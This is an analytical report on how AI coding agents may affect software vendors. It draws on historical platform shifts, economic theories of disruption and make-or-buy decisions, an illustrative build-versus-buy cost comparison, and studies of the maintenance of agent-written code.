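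The shift to mobile created a large new consumer market but did little harm to makers of business software, which kept most of their existing market. SAP, Salesforce and Microsoft wrote phone apps, usually included in the subscription, that gave customers another way to reach data they already stored with those companies.

| Shift | Main buyers | How they paid | Leaders that fell | Leaders or challengers that gained | Rough duration |
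|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS to Windows | Companies and households buying PCs | One-off licence, later a suite | WordPerfect, Lotus | Microsoft, Intuit | 5 years |
| Mainframe to client-server | Large companies | Licence and yearly maintenance | Cullinet, Dun & Bradstreet Software | SAP, Oracle | 10 years |
| Installed to cloud | Companies, often through department heads | Subscription per user | Siebel | Salesforce, Adobe, Microsoft | 10 to 15 years |
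| Desktop to mobile | Mostly consumers | Free with advertising, or small payments | Nokia's Symbian, Microsoft's phone system | Apple, Google | 5 years |

### Why some leaders fell

The best-known explanation comes from Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which studied makers of computer disk drives. They kept losing their market to makers of smaller drives. The smaller drives held less data, so the incumbents' best customers did not want them, and the incumbents sensibly kept improving their existing drives. The newcomers sold to people with simpler needs and improved quickly, and their drives eventually became good enough for everyone. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one. Christensen used the term "disruptive" for products that start out worse by the usual standard but are cheaper or simpler, and that find their first buyers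 at the bottom of the market or outside it.

Salesforce fits this description well. Its early product did less than Siebel's and appealed to small sales teams that would never have installed Siebel. Excel was slow, and in 1988 one magazine gave it 1.3 for performance when its rivals averaged about 7. But it fits the description badly because it entered at the top of the market, listing at about the same $500 as 1-2-3 and requiring a more powerful computer. Christensen himself had trouble applying the theory in advance. In a 2007 interview with BusinessWeek, he expected the iPhone to fail because existing phone makers had strong reasons to fight back.

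Christensen's argument implies that programs written by coding agents will first displace software products among small customers with simple needs. Large companies would switch later, if the programs became good enough for them. If large companies with complicated needs were among the first to cancel, that would not be disruption in his sense.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark had offered a different explanation in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), based on a study of companies that made chip-making machines. They found that established manufacturers often coped with new components but struggled when familiar components were put together in a new way. A company builds its departments, habits and channels of communication around the existing arrangement, and its engineers stop noticing that the parts could be arranged differently. When Canon brought out a machine with parts similar to those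 in Kasper Instruments' machine, Kasper's engineers dismissed it as a copy and missed the changes that made it work.

Lotus's failure closely matches this. Its programmers knew how to calculate a spreadsheet, and calculation barely changed. But the way the program worked with the screen, the mouse and other programs did change, and Lotus carried over its DOS design. SAP managed an equally deep rearrangement, so such a change makes failure more likely but not certain. With AI, a sales database could keep all its parts (the stored records, the rules about who may change them, the screens) while agents do most of the work and people seldom open the screens. A vendor that adds a chat window to its existing screens may be repeating Lotus's mistake.

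David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) is more encouraging for incumbents. It argues that when competitors can easily copy an invention, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as distribution, manufacturing and after-sales service. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner but left the business within years, while General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment, prospered.

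The history of spreadsheets only partly supports the idea that complementary assets, such as customers and salespeople, decide which company wins. The inventors of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, lost their lead to Lotus within a year of 1-2-3's release in 1983. Lotus then had the customers and the salespeople, but it later lost to Microsoft. Preinstalling Office on new computers doesn't fully explain Microsoft's win, since it accounted for only about 7 percent of the company's suite revenue in the two years for which Liebowitz and Margolis had figures. Complementary assets seem to help only while they remain useful on the new platform. Adobe's file formats and trained designers were as valuable under subscription as before, but Siebel's network of installation consultants lost much of its value when customers no longer had to install software.

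If AI makes features easy to copy, Teece's argument favours vendors with data, compliance work and a sales force that customers will still need. It is probably the best theoretical case for absorption, but it doesn't favour vendors whose main asset is an interface that people have learned to use.

### Running the old business and the new one together

All three explanations leave a puzzle, because a large company that sees the change coming can, in principle, set up a separate unit that behaves like a start-up. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) studies two companies that did this. Both had the necessary skills and invested heavily, but they still retreated.

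They describe a firm with an old market and a new one, whose customers want different things. The firm can serve both markets with one shared asset or have a separate one for each. Normally it picks whichever works out better, so it can do at least as well as a newcomer. But some assets belong to the whole firm and cannot be duplicated. Reputation is the main example. If customers in the old market value careful engagement and customers in the new one value speed, no single reputation suits both, and the managers of the two units will fight over it. Top executives cannot write contracts that make each manager care only about the firm as a whole, so the conflict harms even a well-run company. The economists call this a diseconomy of scope, meaning that the two businesses do worse together than apart. It differs from cannibalisation, where the new product takes sales from the old one.

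IBM created a separate division for personal computers in the early 1980s. The division moved fast, used other companies' parts, and grew into a $4 billion business that would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. IBM's name helped the division at first. But when large companies that bought mainframes began buying personal computers from it too, they started to see faults in the small machines as a sign of trouble across IBM. IBM eventually gave the mainframe side control over the division, and lost its power to set the standards for personal computers. Microsoft went through something similar in the late 1990s, when its internet group of more than 4,000 people came into conflict with the managers of Windows. The Windows managers feared that a browser built on open standards would weaken Windows, and they won the dispute.

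Bresnahan and colleagues chose two cases that ended in retreat, and they present them as illustrations, not as a test. Their account of IBM also includes a success. In 1964 the company launched the System 360, a compatible family of mainframes, over the objections of every existing computer product line manager, and it became the most profitable product line in the industry. Adobe avoided the problem by ending its old business. From 2003, Siebel had both an installed product and a hosted one, an arrangement that is risky according to the theory, though the crash makes it hard to say how much harm this did. Microsoft did not release Office for the iPad until March 2014, four years after the tablet went on sale, plausibly because it wanted to protect Windows.

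Of the four explanations, this one raises the least familiar problem for software vendors today. Most discussion of AI and incumbents is about cannibalisation, such as agents reducing the number of seats customers buy. But a payroll vendor also has a reputation for calculating pay correctly every month. If it sells an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, customers may trust its payroll product less, and the managers responsible for that product will want to hold the agent back. A start-up with no payroll product has no such reputation to protect. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, a firm whose businesses must share such an asset can escape the problem only by selling or spinning off one of them.

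### Free code before AI

For decades, companies have been able to use open-source software, whose code anyone may use, read and change, generally free of charge. SugarCRM released a free sales database in 2004, when Salesforce was still a small company. Salesforce kept growing, and SugarCRM later stopped developing its free edition. OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, reached version 1.0 in 2002, but Microsoft continued to dominate office software. In 2004 the second-best-selling suite in shops and online was WordPerfect, with 2.4 percent of the market, according to Computerworld.

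Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Microsoft and Software Survival*, from early 2026, that most companies are not in the software business and would rather not be. They "don't want code, they want a product". Whoever adopts a program must maintain it, patch its security holes and keep up with changing standards for as long as it is in use. Vendors also provide support, connections to other software and help complying with regulations.

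Free code did displace paid products outside business applications. Linux took over most of the market for server operating systems from commercial versions of Unix, and free databases and programming tools ended or shrank many paid ones. Their users were mostly programmers, who could maintain the code themselves. Some of the money moved to new vendors. Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, had revenue of about $3.4 billion a year when IBM bought it in 2019. Cloud companies rent out free databases by the hour, and start-ups have used open-source parts to build the subscription products that AI now threatens.

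AI differs from open source because it can supply some of the labour as well as the code. An agent that writes a program can also fix it, connect it to other systems and move old data into it, which were among the services customers paid vendors for. But the agent cannot take legal responsibility if the payroll is wrong. A program it writes for one company also has no other users to find its faults, whereas any of the thousands of organisations that use Linux may find and repair one. Running the agent also costs money each time, as Thompson points out, which downloading free software never did. The history of open source is therefore good evidence that free code alone does not end software products, but much weaker evidence about code that an agent can also maintain cheaply.

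### Choosing a precedent

Four cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, because Microsoft, an unusually capable and aggressive company, appears in all of them and accounts for a good part of the record. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) finds several waves of creative destruction in the first twenty years of personal computers alone. Counting those waves separately, or adding the arrival of the web, would change the ratio of survivors to casualties. The lists of casualties are also biased towards famous names, because few people write histories of small vendors that quietly closed or adapted.

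Hindsight makes the outcomes look more predictable than they were. In February 1987, the article *Microcomputer Software Field Is Narrowing to Three* quoted a description of Lotus 1-2-3 as the "Rock of Gibraltar" of its market. The three companies were Microsoft, Lotus and Ashton-Tate, a database vendor, and by 1995 only Microsoft was still independent. In 1990 an executive could sensibly have backed OS/2. Theories fitted to such cases afterwards will seem to explain them well, so Christensen's failed forecast about the iPhone deserves as much weight as his account of the disk drives.

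There is also no agreed rule for deciding which earlier shift AI resembles. If agents mainly change how people operate software, the best guide is the shift to Windows, when leading vendors lost their positions in about five years. If they mainly change how vendors charge, a better guide is Adobe's switch to subscriptions, which temporarily reduced its profit. If they mostly give people another way to reach existing data, the closest match is mobile, which barely affected business software vendors. Choosing a precedent therefore means assuming how AI will affect software companies, which is what the precedent is supposed to help predict.

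None of the four shifts made it much easier for customers to write their own programs. Spreadsheet macros came closest, letting accountants and analysts automate their own work without asking a programmer. But macros written for Lotus 1-2-3 ran only in that program or a compatible spreadsheet, so the more of them a company had written, the harder it was to leave Lotus.

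## Theory of whether customers will build or buy

When an accountant wrote a Lotus macro instead of asking for a new program, that was a small make-or-buy decision, a choice between producing something in-house and buying it from a supplier. Companies make this choice for everything from screws to legal advice, and economists have studied it since the 1930s. Their theory helps explain why most businesses buy most of their software, and which costs coding agents would have to reduce before customers built much more of it.

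### Transaction costs and shared costs

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that standard theory didn't explain why companies make some things and buy others. A car maker, for example, can make its own brakes or buy them. Coase argued that buying costs more than the supplier's price, because the buyer also has to find the supplier, agree on terms, check the work and deal with disputes. Economists call these extra costs transaction costs. In Coase's theory, a company makes something itself when organising the work internally costs less than the price plus the transaction costs.

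Oliver Williamson turned this idea into testable predictions. *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), his Nobel lecture, explains that every complicated contract has gaps because nobody can foresee everything. The gaps do little harm when the buyer can easily go elsewhere, but they matter much more when one side has invested in something that would lose value outside the relationship, a condition he calls asset specificity.

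A buyer of standard screws can easily change supplier, but changing is harder when a purchase requires investments specific to one supplier. In the handbook chapter *Transaction Cost Economics*, Tadelis and Williamson (2012) explain that many suppliers may compete for the first contract, but the buyer has few alternatives once it and the winner have adapted to each other. They call this the fundamental transformation. In their simplified model, the buyer pays extra when the contract needs changing and no other supplier can step in. If the first has a probability of 50 percent and the second 80 percent, the probability of paying extra is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent.

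The theory therefore predicts that companies will buy generic things and make specific ones, especially when circumstances change often. Economists had tested it more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly favourable results according to a review that Williamson cites. Companies don't make everything, because an in-house department has weaker incentives than an independent supplier, which keeps what it earns and loses the contract if it does badly. Head office can promise to treat the department like an independent business, but it controls the accounts and can break the promise.

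Packaged software doesn't fit this theory well. A sales database holds the customer's records and follows the customer's procedures, so it becomes highly specific to that customer once it is running. By Williamson's reasoning, many companies should have built their own, but most bought one. The most likely explanation is that the cost sharing Varian described saved customers enough, for decades, to outweigh the risks of depending on a vendor.

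When programs become cheap to write, customers save less by sharing the cost through a vendor, and the expense of dealing with the vendor matters relatively more. That expense includes the vendor's sales and marketing, which customers ultimately pay for and which take up 35 percent of revenue at Salesforce. A company that builds a program for its own staff has to persuade them to use it, but it doesn't need a sales force.

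*The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents can reverse the make-or-buy decision for narrow tools, partly because the computing cost of AI features weakens a vendor's advantage of scale. But this applies only to features that need a model while they run. The paper also predicts that customers will switch between providers instantly because they will have invested almost nothing in any one agent. This seems too optimistic, since a company still has to check a new tool and move its data before relying on it.

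### A cost comparison

The most useful statement of the choice comes from three researchers at the University of Utah. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, compare buying and building for one customer and one workflow (a task such as recording and sharing screen videos), over a period of T months:

Cost of buying = Σpₜ + I + A + S

Cost of building = B(θ) + V(θ) + M + Σ[hₜ + mₜ(θ)] + λF(θ)

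The sign Σ means adding up the monthly amounts from month 1 to month T, and t is the month. For buying, p is the price, I the cost of connecting the product to other systems, A the cost of administering it, and S the cost of being locked in to the vendor. For building, B is the cost of writing the program, V of verifying that it works, and M of migrating from the old product. Each month adds h, for hosting and any AI the program uses while running, and m, for maintenance. The expected cost of failures is λF, where F is the damage and λ a weight that varies with the customer. (F and the other letters have different meanings here from those in the earlier formula F/n + c.)

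The symbol θ stands for the ability of coding agents. Better agents should reduce B, and Malo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether they also reduce V, m and F. Building is a credible alternative when

Cost of building + Δ < Cost of buying

where Δ covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. It is positive if they favour buying on balance and negative if they favour building. Malo and colleagues call the set of workflows that pass this test the software substitution frontier. They put no numbers into the equations, so the amounts in the following example are purely illustrative. A company with 200 users is choosing for the next 36 months.

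| Illustrative cost over 36 months | Symbol | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, 200 users at $25 a month | p | $180,000 | – |
| Integration | I | $20,000 | – |
| Administration | A | $15,000 | – |
| Writing the program | B | – | $20,000 |
| Checking it | V | – | $25,000 |
| Migration | M | – | $15,000 |
| Hosting and upkeep, $3,000 a month | h and m | – | $108,000 |
| Expected failures | λF | – | $45,000 |
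| Total | | $215,000 | $213,000 |

Building is only $2,000 cheaper, which is too small a difference to decide between the two. The table sets lock-in (S) and the unpriced factors (Δ) at zero, and a modest amount for either would decide the choice. The building equation also has no separate term for connecting the new program to other systems, so the cost of writing or upkeep has to include that work. If integration added another $20,000, as it does for the bought product, buying would be clearly cheaper.

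Suppose the program would have cost $200,000 to write before coding agents. Building would then have cost $393,000 in total, and no sensible company would have considered it. The fall to $20,000 makes building a real option. Further progress in writing code would save at most the remaining $20,000, whereas halving hosting and upkeep would save $54,000 and bring the total down to $159,000. The choice between building and buying therefore now depends mostly on what happens after the program is written.

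Whether building is cheaper also depends on how long the company keeps the program. Before anyone uses the program, building costs $60,000 and buying costs $20,000. If the other costs are spread evenly over the three years, building then saves about $1,170 a month, so it becomes cheaper overall only in the 35th month. A company that abandoned its program after two years would have spent about $12,000 more than if it had subscribed.

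The number of users also matters. With 100 users at the same price, buying would cost $125,000, but the company would still have to write, check and maintain the whole program. Per-seat pricing therefore gives large customers the most to gain from building. Christensen's theory of disruption suggests instead that small customers will switch first, because their needs are simple. Both effects are plausible. A small company needs a simpler program but saves less by building it, and a large one can often negotiate a discount that it would lose by leaving.

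### What it costs to keep a program running

People who doubt that customers will build usually cite a rule of thumb that 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) traces the rule to books from 1980, 1981 and 2002, and gives the full range of estimates as 40 to 80 percent. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher estimate of about 90 percent. Taken at face value, the 60 to 80 percent rule means that free code would save a company only 20 to 40 percent of a program's lifetime cost.

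The rule is a weak basis for a forecast about AI. Two of the three books are older than Windows, and all of them describe programs that people wrote by hand. A percentage is also misleading when one part of the total is changing quickly. In the worked example, hosting, upkeep and failures cost $153,000, or 72 percent of the cost of building, which fits the rule well. If writing the software still cost $200,000, that $153,000 would be 39 percent. If agents make the first version cheaper, later costs will make up a larger share of the total even if they don't increase.

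Klotz includes operations, maintenance, enhancement and eventual retirement in the 60 to 80 percent. Enhancement is mostly programming new features, and agents can also fix routine faults, run tests and monitor for breakdowns. Klotz expects the cost of writing a program to fall a lot and the cost of running it to fall moderately. New expenses, such as model fees and staff time spent supervising the models, offset part of the saving on running the program. Security oversight, quality control and adapting the program to new requirements still take a lot of human work.

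Sawada and colleagues looked at who maintains code that agents have written. They followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 popular open-source projects until January 2026. In the first month the agents' files were changed about half as often as the people's, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month onwards. Changes to agents' files were more often new features and less often bug fixes. This is mildly encouraging for companies that build their own software, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also leave code alone because they don't understand it or because nobody runs it.

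The study counted people as making 83 percent of the later changes to the agents' files, but this probably overstates how much of the upkeep agents left to humans. It identified agents by their account names, so a developer who had an agent make a change and submitted it personally would count as human. The files also date from December 2024 to July 2025, when coding agents were new, and the agents' share of upkeep may have grown in the more than a year since.

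A more recent experiment tests whether agents can keep building on their own work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real programs. Agents attempted each later task twice, starting once from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier changes. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own work. The gap grew to 14 points when the tests for all the earlier changes also had to pass.

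The cause was mostly faults that agents had left behind without noticing. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own earlier code already failed an earlier test, and agents then almost never produced a fully working program. When that code passed every earlier test and the next task was not already done, agents did at least about as well as they did with the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is not inherently harder to maintain, as long as each change leaves the earlier functions working.

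This links two costs that appear separately in the equations. A company that spends more on checking (V) should spend less on maintenance (m), because its agents won't keep building on broken code. But the agents in the experiment never saw the tests they were failing. A company has to supply such tests itself, so somebody must know in detail what the program should do. Vendors have learned much of this from years of customers' complaints.

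Cheap code could also increase maintenance work, because there would be more code to maintain. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes this argument and cites a study of about 304,000 changes that AI tools made to public programs. Of the problems the study tracked, 24.2 percent were still present in the latest version it examined. Most were "code smells", meaning untidy code that works, and the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with human programmers. The worry is still reasonable, because a company that can have a new program for $20,000 may end up with fifty of them, each needing hosting, security updates and somebody who remembers what it is for.

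Agents now cut part of the cost that comes after the first version, so the old rule is no longer enough reason to reject building. How much they cut is the most important unknown in comparing building with buying. The studies of public code count changes and faults but don't measure what a company pays.

### Which programs companies should build

The balance will differ from one program to another. Klotz goes through seven factors that researchers have long used to explain decisions to make or buy software, and judges how AI affects each option.

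| Factor | Building with AI | Buying from a vendor that uses AI | Which choice it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost | Far cheaper to write, somewhat cheaper to run | Vendors save too, but probably add features instead of cutting prices | Building for simple programs; little change for complex ones |
| Competitive advantage | Custom programs become affordable for more purposes | Products become easier to customise | Building, where a company's own data or methods matter |
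| Asset specificity | Unusual requirements cost less to meet | More settings and extensions, within limits | Building, if the company can state its requirements clearly |
| Lock-in | The company owns its code but depends on an AI supplier | AI features make leaving harder | Building, moderately |
| Speed | Simple programs arrive almost as fast as a subscription | Mature products have years of features already | Building for new kinds of program; buying for established ones |
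| Quality and compliance | Subtle errors, and the company bears the liability | Vendors have certificates and audit records | Buying, strongly, in regulated fields |
| Organisational capability | Needs people who can direct and check agents | Needs little in-house skill | Buying for companies without those people |

The last factor is a minimum requirement, because a company with nobody who can direct an agent and judge its output can't build safely, even if every other factor favours building. The competitive advantage factor is subject to what Klotz calls a rarity paradox. If every company can build custom software cheaply, having it is no longer an advantage, but skill at producing it remains scarce.

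Companies that build their own software with agents still face lock-in. In Williamson's terms, building a program used to mean doing the whole job inside the company. Now the company owns the code but pays a supplier for the model it uses to change that code, usually by the amount of text the model processes. Klotz calls this a hybrid of making and buying. He thinks this dependence is weaker than dependence on a software vendor, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the company keeps its code if it switches.

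Klotz then sorts business applications into four types. For commodity utilities, such as internal tools, simple reports and basic automation, AI shifts the choice strongly towards building, which becomes the default. The shift is just as strong for custom applications that set a company apart, such as features its customers use or automation of its own unusual processes. For these, Klotz would consider building first and buy only if time is short, the company lacks the skills or the program needs very deep connections to other systems.

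Regulated standard applications include financial reporting tools, health records and staff systems in regulated industries. AI only slightly strengthens the case for building these, and Klotz would still buy them from certified vendors. It strengthens the case even less for mission-critical systems of record, such as core banking or the centre of an ERP suite. A company might build extensions around such a system but keep buying the system itself, which agrees with Mensch's condition that systems of record will stay. The vendor would then lose revenue from its add-on products before its main one.

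Asset specificity, the central idea in Williamson's theory, does little to explain which of these four types of software Klotz would build and which he would buy. He recommends building commodity utilities (which he rates low on asset specificity) and custom applications (high), and buying regulated applications (low) and systems of record (medium to high). The types he would build differ from those he would buy in complexity and, above all, in how much regulation applies to them. Commodity utilities are the most striking case because they are the kind of generic product that Williamson expects companies to buy. Klotz's recommendation to build them makes sense only if writing and running a small program has become cheaper than choosing, connecting and administering a bought one.

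Klotz bases his classification on reasoned judgements, and he says that weighting the factors differently could change the advice. It also reflects European law and what agents could do in early 2026. The division by regulation looks likely to last longer than the division by complexity, because better agents can handle more complicated programs but can't certify themselves. AI suppliers disclaim responsibility for the code their models write, so the company that uses the code remains liable.

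### What companies pay for besides code

Thompson's argument that companies want a product rather than code depends on the same sort of obligation. He accepts that AI will write the vast majority of software, but expects vendors to be the ones using it. In Stratechery, he also concedes that the most popular material on the internet is now made by users, which resembles companies having AI write their own programs. He calls that outcome for software a reasonable bet for 2056.

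INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* describes buying software as a way to transfer risk. A company whose own program leaks staff records has no vendor to sue. A vendor of personnel software also sells compliance with security standards and data protection law, and it spreads the cost over thousands of customers. The shared-cost argument therefore applies to certificates and audits too, and AI has reduced their cost much less than the cost of code. The transfer of risk is only partial, however, because vendors commonly limit their liability, and a customer that loses personal data still has to answer to regulators and its own staff.

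Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst who used to work at Andreessen's firm, thinks writing code was never the hard part. Somebody had to notice that staff were wasting a day a week on a task, work out a better way to do it and convince companies to pay for it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), he cites data showing that a typical large American company uses 350 to 450 SaaS products. Most are little more than a database with some screens on top, and in theory customers could have used a spreadsheet or email instead.

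On this view, a product with five buttons on the screen is valuable because someone worked out which five buttons it should have. Evans thinks it "delusional" to expect middle managers in accounts departments to do this themselves. His example of a program that customers won't replace is Everlaw, which helps lawyers search the documents in a case. Technically it consists of ordinary parts for storing files and managing users, but lawyers want a finished product, a support team and "a throat to choke", meaning somebody to hold responsible.

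In a September 2026 essay, *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans places the ways of doing a task on a scale from improvised to institutionalised. A small firm that hires five graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, an accounting firm that hires thousands, needs a dedicated system, because many people do the task in the same way and mistakes are expensive. At that point a company wants audits, security, maintenance and somebody accountable. Tasks move in both directions along this scale, and a small team within PwC may go back to a spreadsheet because the official system is too rigid.

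AI gives firms another way to improvise, and Evans expects it to shift the thresholds at which they buy software but not to remove the scale. The small firm might keep its spreadsheet for longer and never buy its first recruitment product. That would count as displacement under the definition used earlier, so his account is less reassuring for vendors than his dismissal of home-made software suggests. The most exposed vendors would be those whose customers have only just outgrown a spreadsheet.

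His argument is also stronger for products that don't exist yet than for those that do. An entrepreneur may need years to discover how best to handle supplier invoices, but a company that has used an invoice product for five years already knows which steps and buttons it needs. Malo and colleagues point out that an agent can operate a program through its screen, observe what it does and try to build something similar. They found no proof that this produces a dependable replacement, and the copy would miss any work the vendor does that doesn't appear on the screen. Still, copying a known process is much easier than inventing one, and businesses now spend most of their software money on existing products.

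### Building less, and paying less without leaving

Thompson and Evans compare a vendor's whole product with whatever a customer could build. Malo and colleagues object that the customer needs to build only the functions it uses. A company may subscribe to a professional image editor for staff who only crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A replacement has to do those three things reliably for one set of users. It doesn't need the hundreds of features the vendor maintains for everybody else, so every cost in the building equation is lower.

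This reply is strong where a company uses only a few of a product's functions and its needs rarely change. It is weaker where different departments use different parts of the product, because together they may need most of its functions. It also doesn't help much with compliance, since a payroll program that serves one company must still get that company's taxes right. Some customers say they have found the reply persuasive, and a later section covers surveys in which companies report deciding against purchases because they could build the program instead.

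A company may also benefit from being able to build its own software even if it never does. In the worked example, buying costs $215,000, of which $180,000 goes to the vendor and $35,000 to integration and administration. If better agents halve the cost of hosting and upkeep, building costs $159,000. The customer should then be willing to pay the vendor no more than $124,000, or about $17 per user per month. The vendor spends little on serving one more customer, so it would rather accept $17 than lose the contract. It would keep all 200 seats but lose $56,000 in revenue over three years.

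Williamson's theory explains why this could matter so much to vendors. In what he calls the fundamental transformation, a customer that has settled into a product has few other suppliers to turn to at renewal, so the vendor can charge more. A customer that could realistically build its own replacement has an alternative. INSEAD Knowledge likewise expects customers to threaten to leave, whether or not they would follow through, and expects this to end the habit of raising prices by 5 percent a year.

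A customer's threat to build its own software works only if the vendor believes it. The customer can now have a prototype written for a small fraction of the annual subscription and show it during negotiations. But an experienced salesperson knows that the prototype is the cheap part, and will ask who will maintain it, secure it and take responsibility when it fails. Many small companies won't have good answers. A large company with its own engineers can make the threat convincingly, and it also has the most seats on which to demand a lower price.

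## Theory of competition and pricing when code is cheap

A software vendor can lose customers or have to cut its prices even if none of its customers build their own software. The threat can come from rival vendors, AI companies, agents that operate programs in place of people, or new companies that sell finished work instead of a tool. Each threatens a different part of a vendor's income, and existing vendors have a different response to each.

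### When every vendor's code gets cheaper

Ben Thompson doubts that many companies will write their own software, and he thinks AI helps any one software company viewed in isolation. In Stratechery, he worries about what happens when it helps all of them, and he compares them with newspapers. A local paper could once reach only the area it delivered to. The internet let it reach readers anywhere at almost no cost, which looked like a great opportunity, but every other newspaper and blogger gained the same reach. Papers found readers all over the world but lost their pricing power, and by 2014 their advertising revenue, adjusted for inflation, was back at its 1950s level.

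A simple model shows how this could happen to software. Suppose a market has N customers, and every vendor spends F a year on its program, spends c on serving each customer and charges p. If the vendors share the customers equally, the market can support N(p − c)/F of them. With 10,000 customers, a margin (p − c) of $1,000 and programs that cost $1 million a year, it can support ten vendors. If coding agents cut F to $100,000, the market can support a hundred vendors at the same margin, or the original ten can compete until the margin falls to $100. In the second case the vendors only just cover their costs, and the $900,000 a year that each one saves on its program all goes to its customers through lower prices.

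Real vendors have large costs that coding agents don't cut as directly. Salesforce spends 15 percent of its revenue on research and development, so halving that cost would let it lower prices by only 7.5 percent without reducing its profit. A much larger price cut would require lower profits or lower selling costs. The newspaper comparison also leaves out switching costs, which are much higher for a company with ten years of records in a vendor's database than for a newspaper reader. The comparison therefore fits simple tools better than systems of record.

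Thompson expects competition to be mostly between categories of software. For a decade, founders could pick one business function, write a program for it, hire a sales team and leave neighbouring functions to others. Now customers want to spend less on software so that they can pay for AI, and a vendor that wants to grow has to take over neighbouring functions. He predicts that "the next decade is going to be about fighting for" the industry's existing revenue, with AI companies as the "arms dealers". Benedict Evans, in his Stratechery interview, likewise expects the boundaries between kinds of software to move, so that some products no longer make sense as separate purchases.

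One sign of such a fight is that ServiceNow, which grew by selling software to IT departments, has built an AI product aimed at Salesforce's customers (The Information, *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers*, November 2026).

Competition between vendors moves revenue around within the industry, and large incumbents start with an advantage because they can add functions from neighbouring products to a suite that customers already have, as Microsoft did with Office in the 1990s. *Surviving and thriving in the AI-driven SaaS landscape*, an investor guide from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, adds that AI can help a weak vendor improve its product quickly and move customers over from rivals, though those rivals can use the same migration tools. This competition favours a few strong vendors and may sustain the industry's total revenue, but it offers little to a company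 with one narrow product.

### AI companies as competitors

Evans also asks how far AI companies will move into applications. A vendor's whole product might become "just something that ChatGPT does". Oliver Wyman gives the example of generating an image directly instead of making it in Photoshop.

AI companies have already moved some way in this direction. The menu on Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*, a page about a plug-in for salespeople, lists Claude apps for design, science and security, as well as offers for legal departments, banks and hospitals. The Information reports that Anthropic is also expanding into tools for finance, human resources and sales through its Cowork assistant.

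An AI company has a cost advantage over vendors that use its models. Suppose a task costs the AI company 10 cents in computing, and it charges a software vendor 30 cents for it. The vendor must charge its customers more than 30 cents to make a profit, while the AI company can undercut it and still profit. Economists call adding one markup on top of another double marginalisation. The advantage shrinks if the vendor can switch between similar models, which pushes the 30-cent price down towards the 10-cent cost.

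AI companies may still prefer to supply software vendors rather than compete with them. Evans says that Everlaw, his example of a program that customers won't replace, has no reason to fear competition from Amazon's cloud division, even though that division has the computers and the programmers. However, an AI assistant can read a contract, which cloud computing never could, so an AI company is closer to having a product for lawyers than a cloud provider is.

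Satya Nadella of Microsoft made the same point more broadly in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), saying that every company thinks it can do everything, then finds that the world wants it to do one thing. Microsoft itself fits this poorly, because it succeeded with Office as well as Windows. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he accepted that a successful platform's owner can also sell its own products, as Microsoft did, but said this should not stop others from succeeding on the platform. Intuit succeeded on Windows, but Lotus and WordPerfect did not.

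### Agents as the users of software

In December 2024, Nadella spoke on BG2, a podcast hosted by the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner, and several outlets reported his remarks as a forecast of the collapse of SaaS. According to *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024), the question was whether Microsoft's plan to put its Copilot assistant first would make some existing infrastructure obsolete.

Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* transcribes Nadella's answer at length. He began by saying he would speak about Microsoft's own Dynamics applications, then said that "the notion that business applications exist, that's probably where they'll all collapse" in the era of agents. His reason was that they are "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do to a stored record. Business logic means rules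 such as who has to approve a discount.

Nadella said this logic "is all going to these agents", which will update several databases and won't "discriminate between what the back end is". The back end is the part of a product that users don't see, including the stored data. Once all the logic is in the AI, he said, "people will start replacing the back ends". Nadella's forecast goes further than Arthur Mensch's, in which systems of record stay in place.

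MSDynamicsWorld's *Dynamics 365 in 2025 and Beyond* quotes Nadella as saying that Dynamics back ends were winning many customers and that Microsoft would "go pretty aggressively and try and collapse it all". Dynamics brought in over $5 billion a year at the time, less than its biggest competitors, so Microsoft stood to gain if customers found it easier to change databases. MSDynamicsWorld also points out that Microsoft was still adding dozens of features to the applications it said it would try to collapse.

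Nadella's line about Excel is less radical in context. After asking "Hey, why do I need Excel?", he praised using Excel with Copilot and the programming language Python, which he compared to having a data analyst. He also said that AI might one day "generate all of Excel" and that he expected disruption. But Fisher notes that most of the example describes a better Excel rather than a replacement.

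By June 2026, Nadella was defending the back end of SaaS applications. He told Latent Space that the data model was worth keeping, since "my general ledger better be a general ledger". He also wanted to keep much of the business logic, such as the carefully worked-out definitions behind a company's dashboards. He said vendors needed to separate the data, rules and screens they had always sold together, and find new ways to package and charge for them. This view also suits Microsoft, which now sells agents access to the emails, documents and meeting records in Microsoft 365 through a service called Work IQ. Nadella thinks usage by agents may come to exceed usage by people.

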